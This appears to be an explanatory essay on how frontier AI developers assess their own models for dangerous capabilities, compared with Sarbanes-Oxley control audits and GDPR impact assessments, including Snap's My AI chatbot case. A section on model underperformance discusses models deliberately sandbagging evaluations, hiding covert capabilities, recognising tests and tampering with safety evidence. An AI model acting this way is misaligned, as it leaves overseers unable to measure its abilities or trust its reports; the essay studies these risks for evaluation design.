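# What developer self-assessment can and cannot reveal about dangerous AI capabilities

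## How a developer assesses its own models, and where the assessment can fail

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, test those models for dangerous capabilities. These are abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. Each developer mostly tests its own models. Its employees design and run the tests, its executives decide what the results mean, and the company chooses how much to publish. This is a form of self-assessment, in which a firm judges, through people it employs or directs, whether its product or conduct meets a standard.

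It makes sense for developers to assess their own models because they have access before anyone else and know how the models were trained. But they also earn money from releasing the models, and a finding of danger delays release and adds costs. How much an outsider can learn from the result depends on which mistakes are likely and whether anyone outside the company could notice them.

### What developers publish

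Outsiders see these assessments mainly through three kinds of document. One is the safety framework, a standing policy that sets out which dangers a developer tests for and what it will do about them. Most frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are levels of capability that trigger stronger safeguards or other duties. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, lists twelve companies with a framework, nine of which use such thresholds. The frameworks began as voluntary promises in September 2023, but California law now requires large developers to publish one. They also change often. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had reached version 3.4 of its framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), by July 2026. A month later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging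 Face breach* that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was redoing its own.

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe the model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI has promised to publish its findings on dangerous capabilities with each frontier release. On the day it released GPT-6 Astra, it also published a one-page summary, *Safety overview* (2026).

In a periodic risk report, a developer has to argue as well as describe. Anthropic's policy calls for a report every three to six months that covers all its released models and some that only its staff use, and gives reasons for the company's view of how large the risks are. The August 2026 edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), makes a series of numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. It then lists ways the argument could be wrong, including that models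 may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

### One model, seven steps

Suppose that a company called Alder has trained a model called Tern. Both are inventions, as are the numbers below.

Alder first chooses which harms to worry about, a step called threat modelling. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* counts a harm as severe enough if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Alder's staff talk to biologists and settle on one scenario, in which a person with an undergraduate science degree uses Tern to make a known pathogen. Anthropic and OpenAI both have a threshold that roughly matches this scenario.

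The second step is to build tests. Alder can't ask volunteers to make a pathogen, so it needs proxy tasks that stand in for the dangerous one. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, describes three common approaches. A developer can compare the new model with an older one already judged safe. It can test for a "bottleneck", a skill that experts think ordinary people lack and would need to cause the harm. Or it can simulate a large part of the scenario with real people. Tern is clearly stronger than its predecessor, so the comparison would not show that Tern is safe. Alder writes 200 questions on why laboratory procedures fail, which its biologists consider a bottleneck, and finds that practising virologists answer 62 percent of them correctly. It also recruits 40 novices to attempt a harmless procedure that resembles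 the dangerous one, half of them with Tern's help and half with only the internet.

The third part of the assessment is elicitation, the effort a developer puts into getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools, repeated attempts and sometimes further training. The version of Tern intended for release refuses 50 of the 200 questions and gets 82 right, or 41 percent. That score is a poor measure of Tern's capabilities, because an attacker may find a way round the refusals. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to keep a separate test version with most of the refusals trained out, to match the effort a realistic adversary would make, and to leave a margin for better techniques that outsiders will discover after release. Alder builds such a version and lets it use search tools.

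Fourth, Alder scores the results. Its grading program marks 108 answers correct, or 54 percent. An engineer reads the failures and finds 14 correct answers that the program rejected because of their format, which raises the score to 122, or 61 percent. Of the 20 novices with Tern, 9 complete the procedure, compared with 4 of the 20 without it.

A high score can also be hard to trust, because the model may have seen the test material in training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had already seen the material, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, all in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, and it also found and used two previously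 unknown flaws.

The fifth step is to compare the score with the threshold, which is difficult because Alder defines its threshold in words ("significantly help" a novice) rather than as a score. Its framework treats the question test as reassuring only if the model scores "well below" the experts, and Tern scored 61 percent to their 62. With 200 questions the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, so Tern may well be better than the virologists. The trial with novices looks worrying, but it is so small that chance would produce a gap that wide about one time in six even if Tern made no difference. The Frontier Model Forum counts turning a score into a judgement about real danger among the hardest parts of the work. OpenAI describes its decision as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". It also treats what a single round of elicitation shows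 as a lower bound on the model's ability, and has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule out that the model was. Alder follows the same cautious rule and classes Tern as over the threshold.

Sixth, Alder writes the report. At Anthropic, staff experts draft it and collect internal criticism, and then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. Anthropic's policy lets the company redact material for legal reasons or to protect trade secrets, public safety or privacy, but commits it to disclosing that each redaction exists. Alder publishes both results but withholds the questions.

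Last, Alder acts on the finding by holding Tern back for six weeks, adding filters, and restricting the most advanced biology features to laboratories it has vetted. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", its highest level for cyberattack capability. On September 1 it concluded that Astra had. By then it had delayed parts of the model's development and release, and it announced that the most advanced cyber functions would at first go only to a group of testers. It released Astra on September 3.

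### Six ways to go wrong

Alder did well. It could have gone wrong at almost every step, and the ways of going wrong differ in kind.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, point out that such assessments rely on an inference developers seldom state, which is that a model probably lacks a dangerous capability if testers could not get it to do the proxy tasks. This inference holds only if the testers thought of every relevant danger, chose good proxies, and elicited what the model can do. If any of these conditions fails, even a careful and honest company can publish a false reassurance. The remaining failures come from how people use the tests and the results.

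The faulty grading program was an *honest error in carrying out the assessment*, since the plan was sound but somebody made a mistake in executing it. Such errors can raise a score as easily as lower it, but people do not look equally hard for both kinds. An engineer who expected a high score will look for a mistake when 54 percent comes back, while one who hoped for a low score may not.

*A danger nobody thought of* does not appear in the results. Perhaps Tern is poor at planning but superb at fixing failed experiments, and someone pairs it with another company's model that has the opposite strengths. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that bottleneck tests can miss such combinations because they usually examine one model at a time. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management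 in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent, and most companies scored near zero on commitments to search for previously unknown risks. The scores measure written promises, and a company may do more than it has promised.

*Weak testing* means that the developer looked for the right danger but used too poor a test, or too little effort, to reveal it. The usual form is under-elicitation. If Alder had stopped after testing the release version of Tern, it would have reported 41 percent, twenty points below what the model could do. A badly chosen proxy can also hide the danger. Barnett and Thiergart observe that failing a proxy is reassuring only if the dangerous task cannot be done without also succeeding at the proxy.

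*Favourable interpretation* happens after the evidence has been collected. Alder could have written that Tern scored below the expert average and that the trial found no statistically significant effect. Both statements would be true, but together they would lead a reader to believe something the evidence does not support. Vague wording in a framework makes this easier. Stelling and colleagues found that thresholds often use words like "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition.

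In *selective disclosure*, the company leaves out something relevant that it knows. Alder might publish the question test and never mention the novices. In *falsification*, the company states something it knows is untrue, such as reporting the 41 percent as the score of the version without refusals.

| Failure | Where it arises | Does it need intent? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Mostly eliciting and scoring | No |
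| Danger nobody thought of | Choosing the harms | No |
| Weak testing | Building tests, eliciting | No, though a developer can do it on purpose |
| Favourable interpretation | Comparing with the threshold, writing the report | No; people can talk themselves into it |
| Selective disclosure | Writing the report | Yes, to withhold; not always to mislead |
| Falsification | Scoring, writing the report | Yes |

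The table lists no failures for the seventh step because a developer that finds a danger and releases the model anyway has assessed it correctly, though it may have broken its promises. The seventh step still matters because everyone involved can anticipate it. The people choosing between 41 and 61 percent know which figure would lead to a six-week delay, and this could influence their choice.

Underreporting, in the sense of stating less risk or capability than the firm's own evidence supports, covers only the last three rows. A company that suspects bad results can therefore test weakly and report what it finds accurately, without underreporting. Outsiders can't tell whether the testing was weak on purpose or because the team ran out of time.

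### When the model underperforms

In all of these cases the shortfall comes from the developer. A model might also deliberately do worse on a test than it could. Researchers call this sandbagging, but they use the word for developers too, so it matters who is responsible. Sandbagging by a model arises at the elicitation step and, like weak testing, produces a score that is too low. This can happen even if the developer was careful and sincerely believes the score.

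How much this matters depends on the danger. Barnett and Thiergart argue that when the worry is human misuse, testers need only get as much out of the model as an attacker could, and they can give themselves advantages that attackers lack, such as a version without safety training. When the worry is what a model might do on its own, testers have to get close to the true limit of its abilities, and in 2024 Barnett and Thiergart saw no way to show that anyone had. Anthropic's August 2026 report lists a version of this problem among its limitations, saying that the company's models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

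The difficulty may affect the risk assessment as well as the tests. In its policy, Anthropic anticipates that AI systems will eventually carry out much of the research behind the assessment, and recommends that developers then take seriously the possibility that the models have tampered with key evidence. The August report already contains a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risk from misaligned models.

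### How closely outsiders look

Outside checking comes in four degrees. The lowest is none: the public has the developer's word and whatever it chose to print.

The next is a review of the written report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did this for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the document. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A reviewer with the same access could have caught Alder's favourable interpretation, since Alder's report includes both figures, 61 and 62 percent, but would have had no way to know about a trial that Alder had left out.

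Attestation goes further. In accounting, this means that an independent auditor sees the firm's underlying records and gives a formal opinion on a matter the firm has also assessed itself. AI has nothing so formal yet. The closest equivalent is the work METR published in November 2026, for which Anthropic shared extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. METR's access did not let the public follow the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for the companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

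In independent testing, outsiders get the model itself and run tests they choose. They might have discovered that Tern could score 61 percent when Alder had reported 41. But independent testing is not simply stronger than attestation, because a tester who has the model but not the company's files can show that a published number is too low without learning whether Alder knew.

These arrangements are new, and developers set most of the terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's, and said that evaluators should hold no equity in the firm they examine. Anthropic's policy, which describes the whole practice as "an experiment", requires a full external review only when a report has significant redactions and covers a model past the company's threshold for automating AI research.

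### Why look at accountants and banks

Other industries have assessed themselves for decades, and their records contain evidence that AI cannot yet supply. Under American financial law, managers and outside auditors at many listed companies assess the same controls, so researchers can compare their findings. European privacy law requires organisations to look for risks before they start a high-risk use of personal data, much as Alder does when it chooses which harms to assess. Competition authorities offer leniency to firms that report their own cartels, which directly tests what it takes to make a company confess. Banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold, so a bank saves money if its models estimate less risk.

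The analogy with financial auditing is weakest on measurement standards. Competent auditors can disagree, but they share settled standards that define a misstatement. Capability measurement has no such standards, and developers run and score even the same public benchmarks inconsistently, according to the Frontier Model Forum. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) finds companies' claims about the loss of human control over AI "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence than audit the existing claims.

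If she is right, outside reviewers of AI models cannot yet do some of what auditors do for accounts. An auditor who finds revenue booked in the wrong year can cite the rule that was broken. An outsider who thinks Alder should have classed Tern as dangerous can offer only a different reading of "well below", and Alder can reply that its own reading is also reasonable. Banks also find out fairly soon whether their models predicted their losses, while a developer that wrongly reports a model as harmless may not see evidence of the mistake for years.

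## Financial controls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act: managers' findings beside auditors' findings

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers of American listed companies to assess their company's internal controls, the routines that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts, such as having two people approve each large payment or checking recorded sales against the bank statement. Congress passed the act after Enron, an energy company, and WorldCom, a telephone company, collapsed and investors learned that both had disguised their true performance. Since 2004, auditors have also had to assess these controls at many listed companies, while at the others managers assess them alone.

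### Three layers

Under section 302 of the act, the chief executive and the chief financial officer each sign a statement accepting responsibility for establishing and maintaining the controls. They must sign the regulator's wording unchanged, according to *SOX 404 Disclosures* (2022), a review by Audit Analytics, a firm that compiles company filings.

Section 404(a) requires managers to assess the controls at the end of each financial year and publish their conclusion. Section 404(b) adds attestation by the company's outside auditor, who publishes a separate conclusion.

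The managers' and auditors' conclusions both depend on whether the company has a material weakness, a flaw serious enough that there is a reasonable possibility of a significant misstatement going uncaught. One material weakness makes the controls "ineffective", and accountants call a report with this conclusion adverse. A company can have many lesser flaws, known as deficiencies, and still receive a clean opinion.

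Nearly every listed company has to comply with sections 302 and 404(a), but many are exempt from auditor attestation. A company is exempt if its public float, the value of the shares that outside investors hold, is below $75 million, or if its float is below $700 million and its annual revenue is below $100 million. Most newly listed companies with revenue under $1.235 billion are also exempt for up to five years. The smallest companies have never needed attestation, because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, kept postponing their start date until Congress made the exemption permanent in 2010.

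### What the published reports show

The most recent figures come from the SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), a proposal to exempt many more companies from attestation.

| Type of company | Does an auditor attest? | Managers reporting ineffective controls, 2024 | Average, 2021–2024 | Of those in 2024, share reporting it four years running |
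|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest (usually a float of $700 million or more) | Yes | 4.5% | 5.2% | 11% |
| Middle tier | Mostly | 14.2% | 15.7% | 30% |
| Exempt by size or revenue | No | 39.5% | 41.8% | 69% |

Managers at companies without auditor attestation report far more weaknesses than managers at companies with it. These companies tend to be small, and worse controls are a much more likely explanation than managers being more candid when nobody is checking. According to Audit Analytics, 71.5 percent of adverse management reports in fiscal 2021 cited a shortage of trained accounting staff, a problem that large companies can afford to fix. Attestation may also lower the reported rate by giving companies a reason to fix weaknesses before the end of the year, since the year-end report need not include weaknesses that have already been fixed.

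Comparing managers with auditors at the same companies does not help either. The SEC's staff looked at every company and year for which they had both opinions and found only two disagreements. For 2024, then, the auditors' adverse rates must have been close to the managers' rates in the top two rows. (For 2021, Audit Analytics put the auditors' rate at 5.8 percent overall, against 23.7 percent for all management reports and 38.4 percent for those with no auditor's opinion beside them.)

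Managers might not have reached the same conclusions alone, despite this close agreement. They and the auditors discuss their findings before publishing, and auditing rules require an auditor who finds a material weakness missing from the managers' assessment to tell the board's audit committee in writing. By the time the reports come out, the managers have usually adopted the auditor's finding or persuaded the auditor to drop it. METR's review of Anthropic was more informative about such differences because METR published the point on which it disagreed.

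### Who finds the flaws

To learn whether managers or auditors found a deficiency, researchers need the working records from before the two sides agreed. Jean Bedard and Lynford Graham of Bentley University sampled control deficiencies from several audit firms for 2004 and 2005, including some at companies that had received clean opinions. Their 2011 study, summarised in Bentley University's *Why We Need Independent Auditors*, found that auditors, rather than managers, had detected 72 percent of the deficiencies. Managers often rated the deficiencies they did detect as less severe than the auditors did.

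The difference in ratings matters because only flaws in the most severe category become public. A manager who moves a flaw from that category to the one below keeps it out of the annual report without hiding it from anyone inside the company. This looks like the favourable interpretation that Alder avoided with Tern. But the difference does not prove that the managers were wrong, since auditors may face a lawsuit if they underrate a flaw and so have their own reason to lean towards severity.

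People have long cited the 72 percent figure in the debate over section 404(b), so it matters what the figure can support. The accounting professor Joseph Carcello told a House committee that the study behind it was the "most compelling evidence" on the value of auditors' reports on controls.

Suppose that auditors found 72 of 100 detected flaws and managers found the other 28. Managers found 28 percent of all the flaws in their own controls only if none went undetected. If another 100 went undetected, managers found 14 percent of the total and auditors 36 percent. If 300 went undetected, managers found 7 percent and auditors 18 percent. The ratio of managers' findings to auditors' findings is the same in all three cases, but the share of flaws that anyone detected falls from 100 percent to 25 percent.

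The 72 and the 28 are also not enough to estimate how many flaws both sides missed, because the 72 percent figure credits each flaw to one side only, so the overlap is unknown. Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them, and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Similarly, managers and auditors could search separately and count the flaws that both found. Suppose that auditors, without knowing what managers had found, found only 7 of the managers' 28. That would suggest that auditors catch about a quarter of all flaws. They would have found 79 in all (72 plus 7), so the true total would be about 316, and both sides would have missed 216. Even this estimate would probably be too low, because a flaw that is hard for one side to see tends to be hard for the other.

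Without an auditor, managers might have found more flaws or fewer. They may search less carefully when they know that a professional will check everything. If they would otherwise have found half of the auditors' 72, auditing raised the number of flaws detected by only 36 per hundred. But the SEC points out that the prospect of attestation may also push managers to strengthen their controls, even if the auditor then finds nothing. If managers search mainly because they fear the auditor will find what they missed, they would find fewer than 28 without one, and auditing contributes more than 72. The study's data cannot show which effect is stronger.

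Finally, the data come from the first two years of the regime, when managers had little practice, and the auditing standard changed in 2007. The SEC notes that auditors now have to consider a client's controls in an ordinary audit, even without attestation, which may have reduced both the added cost and the added benefit of a separate opinion. The data therefore support a narrower claim than the one usually made, which is that in 2004 and 2005, most of the known flaws at the sampled companies were on record because a second party had looked. They don't show how well managers would do alone today.

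### Weaknesses that came out later

Restatements reveal some of the flaws that neither managers nor auditors reported. A company restates when it admits that its published accounts were wrong, and the reason is often a control that had been weak all along. Researchers can then check what the company said about its controls at the time.

In *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, Rice and Weber (2011) studied companies that had restated their accounts because of errors traceable to an existing material weakness. They read the control reports that had accompanied the faulty accounts. All of the companies should have reported a weakness, but only 32.4 percent had done so, and the share fell over time. The rest had declared their controls effective, and their auditors had agreed.

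The result reflects as poorly on auditors as on managers, since auditors had to attest to these companies' controls. It also limits what the 72 percent figure could mean, because auditors may find most of the flaws that anyone finds and still miss, or fail to report, most of the serious ones that later do damage.

The 32.4 percent probably understates how often companies with weaknesses report them. Rice and Weber caution that restating companies may not be typical. A company that reports a weakness early and repairs it may never have to restate, so the sample leaves out some cases in which reporting worked. Hindsight may also lower the figure, because a weakness is easier to recognise once the error it allowed has been found.

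Rice and Weber looked at which companies reported their flaws to try to tell whether the others didn't know about theirs or chose not to disclose them. Companies were less likely to report if they needed to raise outside capital, were larger, or paid their auditor more for other services. They were more likely to report if they were in poor financial health or had recently changed their managers or auditor. Some of this could be because flaws are harder to find in large companies. But needing capital gives a company more to lose by admitting a flaw, without making the flaw harder to find.

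*Why did management and auditors fail to identify ineffective internal controls* examined the first round of reports, for 2004. It compared 56 companies that acknowledged weaknesses only in an amended report with 344 that had reported them at the outset. Larger companies, and those that paid their auditors a high share of fees for non-audit work, were again more likely to report late. The finding on fees is relevant to who should pay an auditor. Companies whose audit committees met more often were less likely to report late.

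### What happened to companies that disclosed

Companies would have a reason to disclose weaknesses in their financial controls, even when disclosure hurt them, if silence were risky. In *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, Rice, Weber and Wu (2015) tested whether it was by looking at penalties after a restatement. Global Compliance News describes their sample as 659 companies that restated between November 2004 and the end of 2010. Of these, 134 had reported material weaknesses before announcing the restatement.

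The researchers found no evidence that the silent companies fared worse. Penalties were more likely for the companies that had reported their weaknesses, although the evidence was weaker for SEC sanctions than for other penalties. The likely reason is that managers who declared their controls effective can later plead ignorance, while managers who told investors that their controls were poor cannot.

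Some of the difference may arise because the companies that disclosed had worse problems, which would have drawn penalties anyway. A comparison of this kind cannot fully rule that out. The study also makes disclosure look better than it was, because it includes only companies that restated their accounts and so were caught to some degree. It leaves out any company that kept quiet about a weakness, never had to restate, and faced no penalty.

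The researchers called for stricter enforcement but conceded that it would be difficult. In the American Accounting Association's account of the study, they say that control reporting "involves a high degree of judgment". To punish a false report, a regulator has to show that the managers knew or should have known of the weakness, which is hard to prove when the report rests on judgement. Developers who classify models under thresholds written in words would have the same defence.

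### When senior managers override the controls

Even sound controls are limited, because they work by having one employee check another. Suppose that a clerk cannot book a sale without a signed contract, and that the financial controller reviews every large entry made in the last week of a quarter. This will catch a careless clerk and probably a dishonest one. It does much less against a chief financial officer who tells the controller to approve an entry, because the controller works for the chief financial officer. Accountants call this management override. *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud* (Donelson, Ege and McInnis, 2015) quotes a partner at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers as saying that controls have "little to no effect against collusion".

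Donelson and colleagues tested whether fraud by top managers is more common at companies with weak controls. They collected auditors' opinions on controls from 2004 to 2007 and looked for frauds that came to light between 2005 and 2010, counting both settled shareholder lawsuits over accounting and federal enforcement actions. They paired each company that had a material weakness with a similar company that had none. Fraud later surfaced at 2.49 percent of the companies with weaknesses and at 0.92 percent of the others.

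Weaknesses at the level of the whole company, such as a poor internal audit department or a lack of accounting expertise, predicted fraud. Such weaknesses leave fewer people able to notice what senior managers are doing, or willing to object. Only five of the frauds fitted a different explanation, that a weakness in one account let managers falsify that account. Weak controls also did not predict frauds that began after the weakness had ended, as they should have if they were a symptom of dishonest management. Because a reported weakness might have attracted investigators who then found the fraud, the researchers excluded cases in which the legal complaint mentioned the disclosure, and the result held.

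So strong controls at the top do seem to make override harder, but frauds still often occur without warning. The published version of the study covered some 14,000 opinions and 127 frauds, according to the American Accounting Association's *Much criticized though it has been, this financial rule provides early warning* (2017). Auditors had reported a material weakness before 36 of the frauds but not before the other 91. In about three quarters of the 36 cases, the fraud was already under way during the audit, so the auditor had noticed the poor controls but missed the fraud. Auditors issued about 1,500 adverse opinions in all, so most warnings were not linked to a known fraud.

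The legal complaints named the chief executive in 111 of the 127 cases and the chief financial officer in 108. These two officers sign the statements under section 302. Having to sign may frighten an honest executive into checking more carefully, but the signature adds little information when the signatory is committing the fraud. Alder would have the same problem if its chief executive wanted the novice trial left out of the report on Tern. The employees drafting that report would be in the same position as the financial controller.

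### Whether attestation is worth its cost

Companies have complained about section 404(b) since it took effect, mostly about the cost. The GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found in 2025 that the exact cost is unknown because companies do not report the audit fees for attestation separately and have trouble isolating their internal costs. It therefore looked at 98 companies that had just lost their exemption. Their audit fees rose by a median of about $219,000 in the year of the change, though some of that may have had other causes. Larger companies pay more, but the burden is proportionally heavier for small ones.

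A different objection is that compliance spending is misdirected. In testimony to Congress, Cunningham (2025) argued that companies have come to design their controls "for auditability rather than effectiveness". A well-documented control passes the test whether or not it would catch anything important. He noted that restatements remain common after two decades of compliance. It is hard to know how common they would have been without the Act, but the worry is reasonable wherever an outsider grades a firm on its documents.

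In the best-known reply, *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) compared the audit fees that small companies saved by not needing attestation with the harm from unaudited reports. They estimated that the exemption saved these companies $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014. They also estimated two costs of misreported controls: $719 million in lower operating performance at companies that failed to fix their weaknesses, and a delayed $935 million fall in market value at companies that failed to disclose theirs.

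Adding these two figures together would overstate the damage, because the $935 million is a decline that was only delayed. Investors who bought before the decline paid too much, but the people who sold to them gained. The $719 million is closer to a real loss, and it is still nearly twice the savings. Both figures depend on inferring which companies had weaknesses that they did not report.

More recent evidence suggests otherwise. In 2020 the SEC exempted a further group of companies, with annual revenue under $100 million, from auditor attestation, and many of them stopped buying it. In a 2024 working paper that the SEC cites in support of its new proposal, Jennifer McCallen and colleagues compared them with companies that still needed attestation. They found no significant difference in how many material weaknesses managers disclosed or in the quality of the accounts. Disclosures should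 have dropped if managers depended on auditors for most of what they found.

This is probably the most direct challenge to the 72 percent figure, but it has limits too. The newly exempt companies had recently been through attestation, so their controls may not have had time to weaken. Companies with little revenue also have simpler accounts, which are harder to get wrong. The same result may not hold for a large manufacturer ten years after its last attestation.

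The SEC estimates that fewer than 6 percent of exempt companies voluntarily bought attestation in 2024, which suggests that most managers think it costs more than it is worth to them. Few companies would probably volunteer even if attestation were worth its cost to shareholders, because the benefits of reliable accounts are shared by investors across the whole market, and managers with something to hide gain from not being checked.

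In May 2026 the SEC proposed to exempt 1,596 more companies from auditor attestation, about 60 percent of those that now need it. Companies would still need it if they had a public float of at least $2 billion and had been filing reports for at least five years. The SEC argues that the companies still covered account for about 93.5 percent of the market's total float. It also argues that the newly exempt companies are larger and better established than those already exempt, and that analysts and institutional investors watch them. But it concedes that the newly exempt companies' controls may be good partly because auditors have been testing them.

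Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, objected that the five-year condition would exempt some very large companies. GE Vernova, a power equipment maker with a float of $144 billion, would qualify because it separated from General Electric too recently, although it already has an auditor's opinion on its controls.

The SEC has also given final approval to a new standard for audit firms' own quality control, which takes effect on December 15, 2026, according to *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'* (Bramwell, 2026). The standard could make attestation more reliable for the companies that still have to obtain it. The SEC expects any effect on controls to be gradual at the companies that the proposal would exempt. Because restatements often come years after the original error, controls could be well into a decline before anyone could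 measure it.

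## Data protection impact assessments: a duty to look for risks in advance

Managers reporting under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act assess controls that already exist. European data protection law requires some organisations to assess risks before they start using people's data in a way that could harm those people. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), has required these data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) since May 2018, and the UK kept the duty after leaving the EU. An organisation writing a DPIA has to anticipate harms from the planned use of data, and it usually wants to go ahead with that use.

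### What Article 35 requires

The duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. When a hospital buys software for patient records, the hospital is usually the controller, and the software company, which handles the data on the hospital's instructions, is a processor. The hospital therefore has to assess the risks, although the software company knows far more about how the product works.

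Article 35 applies when a planned use of personal data is "likely to result in a high risk" to people's rights and freedoms, particularly if it involves new technology. Three uses always qualify: automated profiling that leads to serious decisions about people, large-scale use of sensitive data such as health or criminal records, and large-scale monitoring of public places. National regulators publish lists of others. For any other use, the controller decides whether the risk is high enough to require a DPIA.

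A DPIA has to explain what the controller plans to do with the data and why, whether the plan is necessary and proportionate, what risks it poses to people, and how the controller will reduce them. The controller's staff usually write it, sometimes with consultants. If the controller has a data protection officer, it must ask for that person's advice. The controller may not instruct the officer or dismiss them for doing the job, but it may ignore their advice, so the officer has less power than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who has to approve the company's risk reports. The controller must review the DPIA if the risk changes but doesn't have to publish it.

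### When the regulator has to be told

Under Article 36, a controller must consult the regulator before it starts processing data if the DPIA indicates a high risk "in the absence of measures taken by the controller". Read literally, this covers almost every DPIA, because a DPIA is required only when the risk is likely to be high. Regulators read it more narrowly. Greece's data protection authority, the HDPA, cites the regulation's preamble and applies the rule to high risks that the controller "cannot adequately mitigate". The UK regulator also looks at the risk that remains after safeguards.

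On this reading, whether anyone else checks the firm's assessment depends on what the firm concludes. Suppose a firm rates a risk to children as high, adds an age filter, and rates the remaining risk as medium. It can then launch immediately without telling anyone. If it rates the remaining risk as high, it has to wait for the regulator, which has eight weeks to respond, can take another six in complex cases, and can forbid the plan. A firm could avoid this review without lying if it was optimistic about the filter, and it makes that judgment before any child has used the product.

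Financial regulation avoids this problem at large American companies by requiring an auditor to examine the controls, whatever the managers conclude. Anthropic's policy does not entirely avoid it, because mandatory external review depends partly on whether a model has passed a threshold, and the company is the first to judge that.

The number of consultations a regulator receives is a poor guide to how well the system works. A low number could mean that firms are good at reducing risks or that they rate the remaining risks too low. To tell which, the regulator would have to rate the risks itself in a random sample of the DPIAs that ended with a "medium" rating.

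### Snap's five assessments of one chatbot

In May 2023, the messaging app Snapchat had 21 million monthly users in the UK, according to *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. Earlier that year, the app's owner, Snap, had added My AI, a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's models. The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) gives an unusually full record of what Snap wrote about the chatbot's risks and when.

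| Date of DPIA | Remaining risk to users aged 13–17, as recorded | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2023 | High | Snap launched My AI to paying subscribers three days later |
| 13 April 2023 | High | Snap opened it to all UK users six days later |
| 19 May 2023 | High | The ICO formally demanded every version that day |
| 26 May 2023 | High | Snap gave the ICO this version that day |
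| 22 November 2023 | No high risk remaining | The ICO had threatened an enforcement order nearly seven weeks earlier |

The first four versions of Snap's assessment rated each risk in a single word, without explanation. All four recorded that the risk to teenagers was high even after safeguards, and that Snap had "accepted" it. On the face of it, Snap should have consulted the ICO before launching, but it did not. Teenagers made up about 35.5 percent of My AI's average daily UK users in the first weeks.

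The ICO asked informally to see the DPIA that spring. Snap declined, calling it a "live document", and handed it over only after a formal demand. In October the ICO provisionally found that Snap had broken both articles and proposed ordering it to stop processing UK users' data for My AI until it had done a proper DPIA.

Snap replied that the word "high" was a mistake. A senior executive signed a statement saying that meetings in late February had settled on "medium" and that the first DPIA had recorded this incorrectly. According to the statement, the error then carried over into later versions without anyone on the team noticing. The ICO observed that Snap had called its process rigorous yet repeated an important error four times. It nevertheless accepted Snap's explanation and found no breach of Article 36.

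If the explanation is right, probably no one was using these DPIAs to make decisions, since a high risk to children is hard to overlook. Snap said that its detailed risk assessments were in other internal documents, so perhaps it did its real analysis there and wrote the DPIAs only for the record. An outsider who read only the DPIAs would then have thought Snap more worried than it was. To dispute the explanation, the ICO would have had to prove what people had concluded in meetings nine months earlier.

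Unfortunately, other firms could conclude from this that it is safer to rate a risk lower. Snap exposed itself to the charge of failing to consult when it rated the risk "high". If it had written "medium", it would have had to answer only for the quality of its reasoning. Similarly, Rice, Weber and Wu found that among companies that restated their accounts, those that had admitted to weak controls were more likely to face penalties.

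The fifth DPIA was much better. It covered seven general risks, giving for each the safeguards, the alternatives Snap had rejected, and the reasons for the rating, and it had a separate section on teenagers. Snap also changed the product. Earlier DPIAs had counted a notice telling users not to share confidential information as a safeguard, but Snap had then removed that wording, despite evidence that people were sharing sensitive data. It introduced a revised notice in December 2023 and later let parents switch the chatbot off.

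The ICO found that this version complied with Article 35, but it did not decide whether Snap's conclusions were correct. For example, Snap had argued that people would, if anything, be more guarded with My AI than with a search engine. The ICO treated this argument only as evidence that Snap had considered the question. A developer's report on a dangerous capability could pass the same kind of review and still be wrong.

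### Test and Trace: no assessment at all

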